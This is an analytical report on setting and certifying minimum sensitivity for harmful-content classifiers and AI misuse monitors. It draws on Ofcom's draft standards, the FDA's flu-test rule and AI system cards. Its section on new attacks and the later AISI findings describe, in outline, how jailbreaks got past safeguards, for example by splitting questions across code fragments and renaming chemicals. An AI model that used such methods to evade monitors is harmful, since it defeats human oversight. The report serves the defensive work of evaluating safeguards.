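# Minimum sensitivity for harmful-content classifiers, and why a certificate from a fixed test sample can fail after deployment

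## Sensitivity, false alarms and the ways inputs can change

A harmful-content classifier is a program that estimates whether a piece of content is dangerous. Social networks run these classifiers on posts and comments, and AI companies run them on the prompts people send to a language model and on the model's answers. The classifier gives each input a score, usually between 0 and 1. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system flags every input that scores at or above it. The system then blocks the flagged input or passes it to a slower classifier or a human reviewer.

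Operators choose thresholds in different ways. OpenAI's Moderation API, a public screening service, returns a score for each of 13 categories of harm, together with a yes-or-no flag. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) notes that the thresholds behind the flags are not public. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.6 for Detoxify, an open classifier for abusive comments. Earlier researchers had used that value for a different classifier.

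Many systems run two checks in sequence. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), an evaluation of a classifier named Jev, describes a gate that blocks prompts with high scores and lets those with low scores through. For scores in between, the language model writes its answer, Jev scores the answer, and the system withholds it if the score is 0.50 or above. With cut-offs at 0.30 and 0.90, 79 of the 774 prompts that the model had answered, about a tenth, fell into the middle band and needed the second check.

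Large AI companies use the same idea to reduce computing costs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe that needs little computation reads the numbers the model computes while it writes, and passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more. In a month-long trial, the probe escalated about 5.5 per cent of production traffic, and the whole system marked 0.05 per cent of queries for refusal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar pair, in which a fast classifier picks out content on sensitive topics and a reasoning model then decides which responses to block.

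### The basic rates

Suppose a classifier screens 1,000,000 inputs in a month, of which 1,000 are dangerous. Here, "dangerous" means that the rule in force requires the classifier to flag the input.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 960 | 40 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 19,980 | 979,020 | 999,000 |
| Total | 20,940 | 979,060 | 1,000,000 |

Five rates follow from the table.

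| Rate | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (also recall, true positive rate) | Share of dangerous inputs that the classifier flags | 960 / 1,000 = 96% |
| Miss rate (false negative rate) | One minus sensitivity | 40 / 1,000 = 4% |
| False-alarm rate (false positive rate) | Share of harmless inputs that the classifier flags | 19,980 / 999,000 = 2% |
| Precision | Share of flagged inputs that are dangerous | 960 / 20,940 = 4.6% |
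| Prevalence | Share of all inputs that are dangerous | 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.1% |

The classifier catches 96 of every 100 dangerous inputs and raises a false alarm on only 2 of every 100 harmless ones. Even so, more than 95 of every 100 flags are wrong. Harmless inputs outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1, and 2 per cent of a very large group is far more than 96 per cent of a very small one. Writing s for sensitivity, f for the false-alarm rate and π for prevalence:

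precision = sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

To make half of the flags correct at this prevalence and sensitivity, the operator would have to cut false alarms from 19,980 to 960, a false-alarm rate of just under 0.1 per cent.

Precision depends on prevalence, so a published precision figure applies only to the set of examples on which it was measured. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 reports a recall of 0.960 and a precision of 0.737 for the first-stage classifier, which separates conversations about biology from others. For the second-stage reasoning monitor, it reports a recall of 0.838 and a precision of 0.647 on a set of deliberately difficult cases. The 0.647 can't be assumed to hold for ordinary traffic, where dangerous conversations are probably much rarer and most harmless ones are easier to recognise.

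*Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models, notes that the strong classifier in a two-stage system receives only the inputs that the first, less compute-intensive classifier flags. If the first stage flags 96 per cent of dangerous inputs and the second flags 90 per cent of those it receives, the pair catches about 86 per cent (own arithmetic). High sensitivity in either stage alone is therefore weak evidence of high sensitivity in the whole system.

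### Why sensitivity is the rate to guarantee

The most familiar measure of a classifier is accuracy, the share of all inputs that it handles correctly. The classifier in the table has an accuracy of 98.0 per cent. A classifier that never flags anything would score higher on the same inputs, at 99.9 per cent, because it would be wrong only about the 1,000 dangerous ones. When dangerous inputs are rare, missing them barely lowers accuracy.

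Accuracy also gives both errors the same weight, which is rarely appropriate for dangerous content. *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) gives the example of a tumour, where failing to detect a malignant one is far worse than flagging a benign one. By the table's figures, the classifier prevents 960 misses compared with having no classifier, but raises 19,980 false alarms, or about 21 per catch (own arithmetic). Using it is therefore worthwhile if a miss is more than about 21 times as bad as a false alarm. For instructions that help someone build a biological weapon, the ratio is surely much higher. For mildly rude comments it may well be lower, and a strict minimum on sensitivity would then be the wrong requirement.

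The Neyman-Pearson approach, named after two founders of statistical testing, turns this judgement into a procedure. The designer sets an upper limit on the more serious error, then makes the other error as small as possible within that limit. Papers in this tradition call the limited error "type I", so for a harmful-content classifier, type I means a miss. The second step is necessary because a classifier that flags every input has a sensitivity of 100 per cent but is useless.

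False alarms harm the people they flag. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes monitoring as a form of surveillance over users, and reports that monitors flag many people whose harmful request the model was about to decline anyway. In deployment, those people would have their conversations interrupted or sent to a human reviewer, although no harm was going to follow. OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-5 card that it prioritised recall and accepted that its safeguards would sometimes block safe uses. Refusals can also make a system less practical to deploy, as Cunningham and colleagues report of an earlier version of Anthropic's system, which refused 0.38 per cent of production traffic.

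Developers often choose a classifier's threshold to meet a target false-alarm rate. Cunningham and colleagues adjusted several of their classifiers so that each refused 0.1 per cent of WildChat, a fixed collection of real chatbot conversations, and this threshold then determined the sensitivity. The method is convenient because anyone can count refusals on ordinary traffic, whereas measuring sensitivity requires inputs already known to be dangerous. But two systems set to refuse 0.1 per cent of WildChat refused 0.073 and 0.038 per cent of production queries. This difference happened to favour users and was easy to detect by counting refusals, but a similar gap in sensitivity could go unnoticed for months.

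### Four changes after deployment

Statisticians use the term dataset shift for any change over time in how inputs and their correct labels occur together. *Shift Happens* (2021) repeats a common division of these shifts into covariate shift, prior probability shift, concept shift and a category for the rest. A slightly different division is more practical for guaranteeing sensitivity, because sensitivity depends only on the dangerous inputs and how the classifier handles them. For example, an increase in chemistry homework questions before school exams may raise the number of false alarms, but it does not change sensitivity. Four kinds of change can affect sensitivity.

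**Prevalence changes.** After a poisoning case makes the news, ten times as many people ask for the same dangerous instructions, in the same words as before. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) calls this prior probability shift: the shares of the classes change, while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Sensitivity therefore stays at 96 per cent, but with 10,000 dangerous inputs in the million instead of 1,000, misses rise from 40 to 400 and precision rises from 4.6 to about 33 per cent (own arithmetic). A guarantee of precision is thus more fragile than one of sensitivity when prevalence changes. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studied systems that answer only when they are confident enough, and found that the precision of an unadjusted system fell to 0.753 when requests outside its scope reached 30 per cent of the traffic.

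**The mix of kinds changes.** Dangerous inputs come in kinds, such as topics, languages and formats, and a classifier may catch some kinds more reliably than others. For example, nearly all the dangerous prompts in the test sample might be in English, while a year later half are in Indonesian. If the classifier catches the kinds that become more common less often, its overall sensitivity falls even though the classifier hasn't changed. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) describes a similar change, local covariate shift, which affects only certain regions of the population.

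**A new kind of attack appears.** Attackers begin to split a forbidden question into fragments, scatter them through computer code and ask the model to reassemble them. Cunningham and colleagues found that this got past the input filter of Anthropic's earlier classifiers. In another new attack, the model replaced the names of chemicals with innocent words such as "food flavorings", so a filter that read only the answer did not detect anything harmful. On a fixed test of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks (artificially generated attempts to get around a model's safeguards), those earlier classifiers had cut the success rate from 86 to 4.4 per cent, according to the overview in *Exstill*. That figure covers only the attacks in the test set, not those that nobody thought to include.

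**The rule changes.** A platform that used to permit advertisements for vaping products bans them from 1 July, so a post that counted as harmless in June is now dangerous. The inputs can stay the same while the correct labels change. The mismatch may also exist from the first day of deployment. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, say that deployed safety classifiers often fail because traffic evolves or because the classifier applies the policy it learned in training when the deployer wants a different one. Changes to the rule are hard to detect from the inputs. *Available Guardrails* points out that if only the correct outcomes change and the distribution of inputs doesn't, comparing old and new inputs can't correct the error. Someone has to label new examples to do that.

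An operator who watches only unlabelled traffic may be unable to tell which change has occurred. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* states that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish prior probability shift from covariate shift. A rise in flags might mean that harmful content has become more common, which leaves sensitivity intact, or that the composition of the traffic has changed, in which case sensitivity may have fallen.

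People who adapt to the classifier can deliberately change the mix of inputs and create new kinds. Someone who discovers that requests in a certain format get through will use that format again and tell others, and soon it makes up a larger share of the dangerous traffic. Someone more patient will invent a format that is new to the classifier. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) treats distribution shift and targeted evasion as separate failure modes. This distinction is useful because accidental changes can raise sensitivity as easily as lower it, whereas people trying to get through push the traffic only towards inputs that the classifier misses.

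### What a certificate is

Evaluators estimate a classifier's sensitivity from a sample because they can't observe it on every input the classifier will receive. They draw dangerous inputs from a population (the test population), run the classifier on them at the threshold it will use in service, and count how many it flags. If the count is high enough, they can issue a certificate stating, with a given confidence such as 95 per cent, that sensitivity on the test population is at least the required minimum.

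A certificate needs a confidence level because samples vary by chance. *Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review of methods for data in which one class is rare, warns that a classifier tuned to meet an error limit exactly on a sample still has a real risk of exceeding that limit in the population. A certificate accounts for this risk, and evaluators need little more than the sample size and the number of misses to compute one.

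But the 95 per cent covers only the uncertainty from random sampling. *Available Guardrails* states that all its formal guarantees apply only to the distribution used for certification. Distributions can easily differ, even within the paper's own data. In CLINC, a standard benchmark of requests to a digital assistant, 18.18 per cent of the official test set lay outside the assistant's scope, compared with 6.25 per cent of the pool used for evaluation.

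Developers often assemble the test population for a safety classifier by hand. OpenAI tested the misuse monitors for GPT-6 Astra on a mixture of borderline and high-risk cases from production, conversations its investigators had picked out, and synthetic examples of behaviour it had not yet seen in production. The difficult set for the GPT-5 reasoning monitor included successful jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. Results on such a set may understate how well a monitor handles ordinary dangerous requests, which are easier, and overstate how well it handles an attack that OpenAI has not yet thought of.

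Suppose an operator obtains a certificate in March that a classifier's sensitivity is at least 95 per cent, and changes neither the classifier nor the threshold. By April, the prevalence, the mix, the kinds of danger or the rule may have changed. What can the operator still conclude from the March certificate about the share of dangerous inputs the classifier will catch in April?

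## What a minimum sensitivity requirement has to specify

The operator's conclusions in April depend first on what the classifier was required to achieve in March. Suppose the rule was "catch at least 95 per cent of dangerous messages". Two careful evaluators could apply that rule to the same classifier and the same month of traffic, and one could pass it while the other failed it, because the rule leaves out several points that determine what the percentage means.

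### The choices behind a percentage

Evaluators have to know what counts as one case. Suppose a user needs answers to three requests to complete a dangerous recipe, and the classifier flags each request with 70 per cent probability, independently of the others. If each message is a case, sensitivity is 70 per cent. If the whole conversation is a case and one flag is enough, sensitivity is 97.3 per cent (1 − 0.3³). The higher figure overstates how well the classifier works. In about 6 per cent of these conversations, the first flag comes only at the third request, when the user already has two of the answers. The flags are also unlikely to be independent, because someone who has found a wording that evades the classifier will probably use it for all three requests.

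The rule also has to define what counts as a catch. If a classifier flags a post and a human moderator then wrongly clears it, the classifier has caught the post but the platform has missed it. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, is preparing to accredit tools that detect terrorism content and child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA). According to its *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026), the UK's National Crime Agency raised a related point and suggested assessing the whole process from end to end, because several tools working together can affect the result.

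The rule must also specify the severity of the content it covers. A question about how nerve agents affect the body and a request for a synthesis route both concern chemical weapons, but the second is easier for a classifier to recognise as dangerous. Another respondent told Ofcom that a classifier built to detect sexual extortion may label the solicitation of child abuse images as benign. That label is correct under a rule about extortion but is a miss under a rule about all child sexual abuse. Google added that platforms and countries define terrorism content differently.

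Even with a clear definition, someone has to judge whether each test input meets it, and the standard they apply changes the measured sensitivity. Under the UK's Online Safety Act, a platform judges content to be illegal if it has "reasonable grounds to infer" that the content amounts to an offence. Ofcom says this is not a criminal threshold. Suppose that 1,000 posts meet the criminal standard and another 500 meet only the platform's. A classifier that flags 970 of the first group and 350 of the second has a sensitivity of 97 per cent by the criminal standard and 88 per cent by the platform's (own arithmetic). Labelling errors also affect the result. If 6 per cent of the test inputs labelled dangerous are not dangerous, a perfect classifier will score 94 per cent and fail a 95 per cent minimum.

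The population is the group of dangerous inputs the percentage applies to, such as all those that users of one service sent last quarter. Developers can easily choose a population that makes the task look easier than it is. For example, an operator who collects dangerous inputs from the classifier's past flags will leave out the ones it missed.

A requirement of "at least 95 per cent" sensitivity can refer to the result in the test sample or to the true rate in the population. A classifier that catches 96 of 100 dangerous test inputs passes if the requirement refers to the sample. It fails if the requirement refers to the population, because the result shows with 95 per cent confidence only that sensitivity is above about 91 per cent (own arithmetic). A requirement therefore needs to state a confidence level, and the evaluator needs enough test cases to reach it.

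The minimum can apply to all dangerous inputs together or to each kind separately. If a classifier catches 882 of 900 dangerous prompts in English and 68 of 100 in Indonesian, it catches exactly 95 per cent overall, but almost a third of the Indonesian prompts get through. A minimum for each language would reveal the problem. But someone has to list the kinds in advance and find enough examples of each, which may be very hard for rare ones.

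Finally, the rule has to state how long a pass lasts and which events end it early. Obvious candidates are a new version of the classifier, a change of threshold, and a change in the definition of danger. Cyacomb, a developer of detection tools, asked Ofcom which changes to a product would take it outside its original accreditation. Ofcom replied that it would consider the effect of software updates when it implements the scheme.

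A requirement that settles all these points might read: "In each supported language, the system must block at least 95 per cent of the conversations in which a user seeks practical help with making a chemical weapon, as judged by at least two of three trained chemists. A block counts only if it comes before any harmful answer. A random sample from the latest quarter's traffic must show this rate at 95 per cent confidence. A pass lapses after six months, or when the operator changes the model, the classifier or the threshold."

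### The price of a higher minimum

An operator can raise the sensitivity of an existing classifier by lowering its threshold, but this also raises the number of false alarms. How fast they rise depends on how well the classifier separates dangerous inputs from harmless ones.

A simple model gives an idea of the size. Suppose the scores of harmless inputs follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of dangerous inputs follow a bell curve of the same width with a higher mean, d. To catch a share s of the dangerous inputs, the operator sets the threshold at d − z(s), where z(s) is the point below which a share s of a standard bell curve lies. It is 1.645 for 95 per cent and 2.326 for 99 per cent. Writing Φ(x) for the share of a standard bell curve below x, the false-alarm rate is:

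f = Φ(z(s) − d)

The table shows the results for a good classifier, whose means are 4 standard deviations apart, and a poor one, whose means are 2 standard deviations apart (own arithmetic).

| Sensitivity | False-alarm rate, means 4 apart | False-alarm rate, means 2 apart |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.3% | 24% |
| 95% | 0.9% | 36% |
| 99% | 4.7% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 18% | 86% |

In a month with 1,000 dangerous inputs and 999,000 harmless ones, raising the good classifier's sensitivity from 95 to 99 per cent catches 40 more dangerous inputs and adds about 37,800 false alarms, or roughly 945 for each extra catch. The same change adds more than 6,600 false alarms per extra catch for the poor classifier. The choice between two minimums should weigh these figures against the harm of a miss. The average number of false alarms per catch is far lower, so using it would understate how many false alarms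 the last few percentage points add.

Real scores may separate dangerous inputs from harmless ones less well than scores in the model do. Suppose that a classifier easily catches 97 per cent of dangerous inputs, but the other 3 per cent are disguised so well that their scores have the same distribution as those of harmless inputs. To reach 99 per cent, the operator has to catch two-thirds of the disguised inputs, which means also flagging two-thirds of the harmless ones. The operator needs a better classifier, because lowering the threshold cannot separate the disguised inputs from the harmless ones.

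A minimum sensitivity requirement must also limit false alarms. Otherwise, an operator could meet any minimum by flagging everything, or a minimum of 95 per cent by flagging 95 per cent of inputs at random. With limits on both errors, the operator needs a classifier that can distinguish harmful inputs from harmless ones. In the model above, the two means must be about 4.7 standard deviations apart to achieve a sensitivity of 95 per cent with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, and about 5.4 apart to raise the sensitivity to 99 per cent at the same false-alarm rate. If no available classifier is that good, the regulator has to lower the minimum, tolerate more false alarms or exempt some cases.

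The limit on false alarms needs its own definition of the population it covers. A system with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent across all traffic could still block a third of the questions from toxicology students, who make up a tiny share of users.

### The UK standards for terrorism and child-abuse content

The Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom issue a Technology Notice, an order that can require a social network or search engine to use accredited technology to find terrorism or CSEA content. Accredited technology must meet minimum standards of accuracy, which a government minister approves and publishes on Ofcom's advice. Ofcom says it knows of no other regulator that has tried to set such standards. It published its advice and a draft of the standards on 8 May 2026, and the government published the final version, *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content*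 (2026), on 4 September. The details below come from the May draft, and the final text may differ.

The draft in Ofcom's advice bases accreditation on an audit. The developer answers a set of questions and submits evidence for each answer. An assessor, either Ofcom or someone it appoints, then grades the evidence:

- 5 points if it is robust and comprehensive
- 1 point if it has notable limitations
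- 0 points if it falls short of that, or appears misleading or inaccurate

The questions belong to 16 objectives under four principles: technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability. To score an objective, the assessor adds up the points for its questions, divides the total by the highest possible total and multiplies by 100. The score for a principle comes from the same calculation across all of its questions. A technology has to reach every one of these pass marks:

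| Score | Pass mark (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Objective 1.1, performance metrics | 80 |
| Each of the other 15 objectives | 40 |
| Each of the four principles | 60 |
| Overall (30% each for technical performance, fairness and robustness, 10% for maintainability) | 60 |

The overall pass mark has no effect of its own, because a weighted average of four scores of at least 60 can't be below 60. The mark of 80 is stricter than the others. If objective 1.1 had four questions, a developer with three grades of 5 would pass with a 1 on the fourth question, scoring exactly 80, but would fail with a 0, scoring 75 (own arithmetic).

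The 80 is a score for the quality of the evidence, not a requirement to catch 80 per cent of illegal content. To meet Objective 1.1, a developer needs a comprehensive evaluation against "the false positive rate and other appropriate performance metrics". The results must show that the technology can detect the content, and the developer must have used them to judge it suitable for its intended environment. The draft sets no numerical minimum for sensitivity or limit on false alarms. Its list of definitions includes the false positive rate but not sensitivity or missed cases. If a developer thoroughly and honestly documented a sensitivity of 70 per cent, the assessor would have no numerical threshold for deciding whether that was good enough.

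The emphasis on false alarms follows from the purpose of accreditation. Ofcom explains that accreditation was added to the Act to safeguard users' rights by reducing the risk that a tool wrongly flags legal content. It also stresses that accreditation makes a technology eligible for a Technology Notice but does not amount to approval. Before issuing a notice, Ofcom must still decide that using the technology on the particular service is necessary and proportionate.

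The draft can excuse developers from parts of three objectives, or from the whole objective. These are marked with an asterisk: checking outputs against expert human judgement, identifying and reducing bias, and processing data consistently. Developers may lack evidence on these points if they built their technology without access to its inputs and outputs or to the training data. They must first provide whatever evidence they can, and look for alternatives where they can't see the data directly. If they still have none, they must confirm how they developed the technology, explain why they have no evidence and describe the steps they took to make sure of this. If the assessor accepts the reason, the question or the whole objective is excluded from the calculation.

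Excluding questions can turn a fail into a pass. Suppose a principle has ten questions, and the developer receives five grades of 5, two of 1 and three of 0. The score is 27 out of 50, or 54 per cent, which is a fail. If the assessor excludes the three questions graded 0, the same technology scores 27 out of 35, or 77 per cent, which is a pass (own arithmetic). The exclusion is fair to a developer who has no lawful access to child-abuse images, but it can leave the assessor knowing less about the tools that are hardest to check.

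### The dispute over independent testing

In December 2024, Ofcom put forward a stricter option. Every technology would be audited, and in a possible second stage Ofcom or a third party would test it against benchmarked thresholds, using the same test data for all technologies in a category. The thresholds could have included a minimum sensitivity. In May 2026, Ofcom recommended only the audit.

Several responses to the consultation favoured common test data. The National Crime Agency told Ofcom that testing all technologies on the same datasets, including real child-abuse images, could help build trust in the assessment. Videntifier, commenting on tools that match images against databases of known illegal material, wanted developers to report results on named databases or on a standard one. X, the social network, asked for continuous evaluation on its own service instead of on hypothetical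 ones.

Another, simpler argument for independent testing is that developers have an interest in good results. Ofcom notes that even if it told developers which datasets to use, it would have no straightforward way to know whether they had run the tests honestly or used extra processing to artificially improve the results. Ofcom gives this as a reason for not prescribing datasets in the audit. But the same difficulty applies when developers choose the datasets themselves, and it is a strong reason to have someone else run the test.

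Ofcom's main objections concern cost and participation. It accepted that independent testing might increase costs and complexity and so deter developers, who apply for accreditation voluntarily. One respondent feared that the developers of a few accredited products would form an oligopoly and charge platforms inflated prices. Test data are also a problem, especially child-abuse images, which few organisations may lawfully hold. The National Crime Agency favoured shared datasets but asked who would supply, check and store them legally.

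Ofcom also argues that accreditation is too early for some tests, because it doesn't yet know which service will use the technology. This is sensible, since a result on one platform may not hold on another. But Ofcom has undertaken only to consider commissioning independent compatibility testing for the service in question before it issues a Technology Notice. A platform could therefore have to use a technology whose sensitivity only its developer has measured. Common testing at accreditation would have provided at least one independent figure, even if later tests on a particular service had to correct it.

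One respondent, the National Crime Agency, recommended an explicit ratio of benign to illegal content in test data. Ofcom declined to fix one, but agreed that the balance matters and said an independent test set would ideally reflect real services, where most content is benign. The ratio affects precision, but not sensitivity or the false-alarm rate. A standard that set limits on both rates could therefore leave the ratio open, provided the test set contained enough items of both types and they resembled those on real services.

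Respondents also raised questions about drift, meaning gradual change after deployment. The draft has an objective called "Consistent Performance Over Time", and one respondent told Ofcom it was unclear how to measure this. Another said that developers of machine-learning systems should expect drift in both the inputs and their correct labels, so the systems need regular maintenance. Ofcom referred them to its illustrative audit questions, which cover records of performance across updates and the criteria for retraining a model. An auditor can use these questions to check whether a developer has a plan for drift. But without a minimum sensitivity, there is no fixed level below which the technology would lose its accreditation.

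### A numerical rule from medicine

US regulators have set the kind of number that the UK draft leaves out, for a test whose target also changes over time. Rapid influenza antigen tests check a patient's sample for flu virus proteins, and many doctors use them in their own offices. After evidence accumulated that the tests on the market performed poorly and led to many wrong diagnoses, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) moved them into a stricter legal class and set minimum performance criteria in a final order in the Federal Register (2017). The rule is section 866.3328 of title 21 of the federal code, and the eCFR, the code's online edition, still lists it.

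A manufacturer can compare its test with either of two reference methods. Nucleic acid tests detect the virus's genetic material, while viral culture detects virus that can still grow. The minimum depends on the method and the type of flu:

| Reference method | Virus | Minimum sensitivity in the study | Minimum lower confidence limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleic acid test | Influenza A and B | 80% | 70% |
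| Viral culture | Influenza A | 90% | 80% |
| Viral culture | Influenza B | 80% | 70% |

The confidence limit is the lower end of a 95 per cent confidence interval, and a test has to meet both figures. If it detects 40 of 50 infections, its estimated sensitivity is 80 per cent but the lower limit is about 67 per cent, so it fails. If it detects 80 of 100, the lower limit is about 71 per cent and it passes (own arithmetic, using the Score method from the FDA's guidance). To limit false alarms, the rule also requires the test to give a negative result for at least 95 per cent of samples without flu, with a lower confidence limit of at least 90 per cent.

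The minimum for influenza A is 10 percentage points lower when the reference is a nucleic acid test than when it is culture. Nucleic acid tests are more sensitive than culture, so they probably count more patients as infected, including some with too little virus for an antigen test to find. One commenter in the Federal Register warned that users might compare the published sensitivities of two products without noticing that the references differed, and that manufacturers would try both methods and submit the results even if only one comparison passed. The FDA kept both references because culture is still accurate if a laboratory performs it correctly. The equivalent for a content classifier would be to let a developer choose between a panel of reviewers that counts borderline content as harmful and one that counts only clear cases, with a higher minimum for the second panel.

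The FDA also had to decide whether to require an average across all kinds or a minimum for each kind. After a commenter asked for clarity, it specified that a test must meet the criteria for every type of specimen the manufacturer claims it can handle. It did not set a minimum for each age group, although another commenter had objected that the share of children and adults in a study could bias the overall result. The FDA replied that before it clears a test, it examines results by age group and considers whether they are similar.

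These minimums partly reflect what the technology can do. The new rule was clearly stricter than the FDA's 2011 guidance, which had recommended a lower confidence limit above 60 per cent for influenza A and above 55 per cent for influenza B. But the same guidance recommended a sensitivity of at least 90 per cent for nucleic acid tests, and the FDA defended the lower figure for antigen tests by citing the known limits of their method. A regulator of content classifiers would also have to choose between a minimum based on the harm of a missed case and one that existing products can meet.

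A sensitivity of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent would not suit most content classifiers. If one input in 1,000 is dangerous, fewer than 2 per cent of flags would be correct at those rates (own arithmetic).

The American experience supports those who wanted independent testing in the UK. The FDA compared the results manufacturers had submitted with later studies in the scientific literature, and found that some products performed "considerably worse" in the field than in the studies that had supported their clearance. Another commenter said this was because manufacturers run their studies under closely controlled conditions, with the best types of sample, proper storage and good timing, which ordinary clinics often can't match. The FDA agreed that performance varies in practice, and said that studies should cover a range of sites representative of those where people will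 use the test.

The FDA also planned for changes in the virus. Each year, manufacturers must check their tests against current flu strains, which the FDA chooses in consultation with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC intended to supply every manufacturer with the same panel of viruses and a standard protocol, similar to the common test data that some respondents wanted from Ofcom. By 31 July each year, manufacturers must include the last three years of results in the product's labelling or link to them there. If a new strain causes a public health emergency, manufacturers must have their products tested within 30 days of the FDA's notice that samples are available, and publish the results within 60 days of that notice.

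The annual check is much weaker than the original clinical study. It establishes only whether the test reacts to each strain at some concentration of virus. If the test fails to detect a strain, the manufacturer has to say so in the labelling. The FDA cautions in the Federal Register that the check gives no direct information about performance on samples from patients. A test could therefore react to every strain in the panel every year while its sensitivity among patients fell below 80 per cent.

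## When exceptions are justified and how they can empty the requirement

An operator whose classifier falls short of its minimum may find it easiest to ask for an exception, because this leaves the minimum and the limit on false alarms unchanged and doesn't require a better classifier. But an exception can raise the reported sensitivity without the classifier stopping any more dangerous inputs.

Suppose the rule requires a sensitivity of 95 per cent, and the classifier fails because it catches only 900 of 1,000 dangerous inputs, or 90 per cent. The operator then exempts 60 of the 100 missed inputs because they use coded slang. The classifier now catches 900 of the remaining 940, or 95.7 per cent (own arithmetic), and passes, although it still misses the same 100 inputs.

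The gain comes entirely from choosing the exempt inputs from among the misses. If the operator had exempted 60 dangerous inputs at random, the classifier would have caught about 54 of them, and the reported sensitivity would have stayed at about 90 per cent. An operator who can pick exceptions from a list of misses can get almost any classifier past any minimum. A classifier that catches only 500 of 1,000 dangerous inputs reaches 95 per cent after the operator exempts 474 of the misses.

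### Grounds for an exception

Some dangerous inputs look the same as harmless ones. A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack may use identical words to ask for help growing a virus. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, point out that when two classes overlap heavily, a classifier that must decide every case may be unable to keep both error rates within their limits, even with perfect knowledge of both classes. In the bell-curve model used earlier, with means 2 standard deviations apart, no threshold can bring both error rates below about 16 per cent (own arithmetic), so a requirement that capped each at 10 per cent would be impossible to meet.

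To justify an exception on this ground, the operator should test whether trained experts, given only the classifier's input, can tell the exempt kind from the harmless inputs that resemble it. They won't be able to if the two are alike, as the disguised inputs described earlier were. If they can, the classifier is at fault, and an exception would remove the pressure to improve it. The operator also has to show how many harmless inputs the classifier would flag in order to catch the exempt kind. If 50,000 harmless questions a month resemble 60 dangerous ones, catching half of the 60 means flagging about 25,000 harmless questions, or more than 800 for each catch (own arithmetic). Whether that is too many depends on how much harm a miss would do.

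Whether a classifier can tell two inputs apart depends on how much it reads. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across several conversations, because a single message may not reveal them. A harmful user's question about a virus may look the same as a student's, but a month of questions from that user's account will look different. An exception for single messages therefore shouldn't extend to the account as a whole.

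Operators can also argue that another safeguard covers the exempt kind of input. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-5.6's refusals of dangerous biology requests separately from its classifiers, so that the two would be less likely to fail on the same inputs. A second safeguard is a good reason for an exception if the operator has tested it on the exempt inputs. Its average performance is weak evidence, since an input that one safeguard misses may be hard for the other too.

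The same system card illustrates how much the misses of two checks can overlap. On a deliberately difficult set of cybersecurity cases, OpenAI's monitoring had a recall of 74.9 per cent on prompts and 79.8 per cent on the model's answers. If the two checks missed cases independently, at least one of them would flag about 95 per cent of cases (own arithmetic). OpenAI reports an overall recall of 80.6 per cent. That figure probably counts a case as caught if either check flagged it. If so, checking prompts as well as answers raised recall by less than one percentage point. The misses of separately trained safeguards may overlap less, but the operator has to measure the overlap.

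Attackers can also defeat several safeguards with one method. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the GPT-5.6 safeguards in several rounds. In each round it found jailbreaks, often within hours, that worked across many cybersecurity requests. Some let the model complete long tasks such as developing exploits. The testers had information about the safeguards that real attackers would lack, and OpenAI worked to fix each jailbreak they reported. The institute still expected further testing to find similar ones.

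For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI combines classifiers and the model's own refusals with offline detection of abuse. Offline detection may lead to a ban, but it can't replace a block if it finds the abuse only after the user has the answer.

Vetting users is a different kind of ground, because it adds information that the text of a request doesn't contain. A security tester and a criminal may both ask for a working exploit, and the difference lies in whether the owner of the target has agreed. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, in its version of October 2026, relaxes the cybersecurity safeguards on several Claude models for approved users, in three tiers:

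| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems to find weaknesses, exploit development | Organisations only | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only | Up to 25 |

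Anthropic asks for more evidence at higher tiers. To get Red Team Access, a company's own testing team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and must show certifications, published work or a redacted test report. Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks. An earlier version of the rules, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, explains that approval lifts blocks only on work with a legitimate defensive use, and never on activities such as writing ransomware.

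Records of what approved users do would be the best evidence for such an exception. Anthropic generally requires these users to let it retain their data, and it also requires human review of automated safety flags by default. An auditor could sample the records and count the requests that went beyond the authorised work. Those requests are still dangerous and should stay in the sensitivity calculation, even though the user passed vetting.

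The main weakness of vetting is that it shows who someone is more reliably than what they will do. Approved users can also pass their access on, a risk Anthropic gives as one of its reasons for turning organisations down. Even a close look at someone's conduct may not reveal their purpose. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, Anthropic cut off users who had hidden their location and the aim of their work, but does not know whether they were trying to develop a pathogen.

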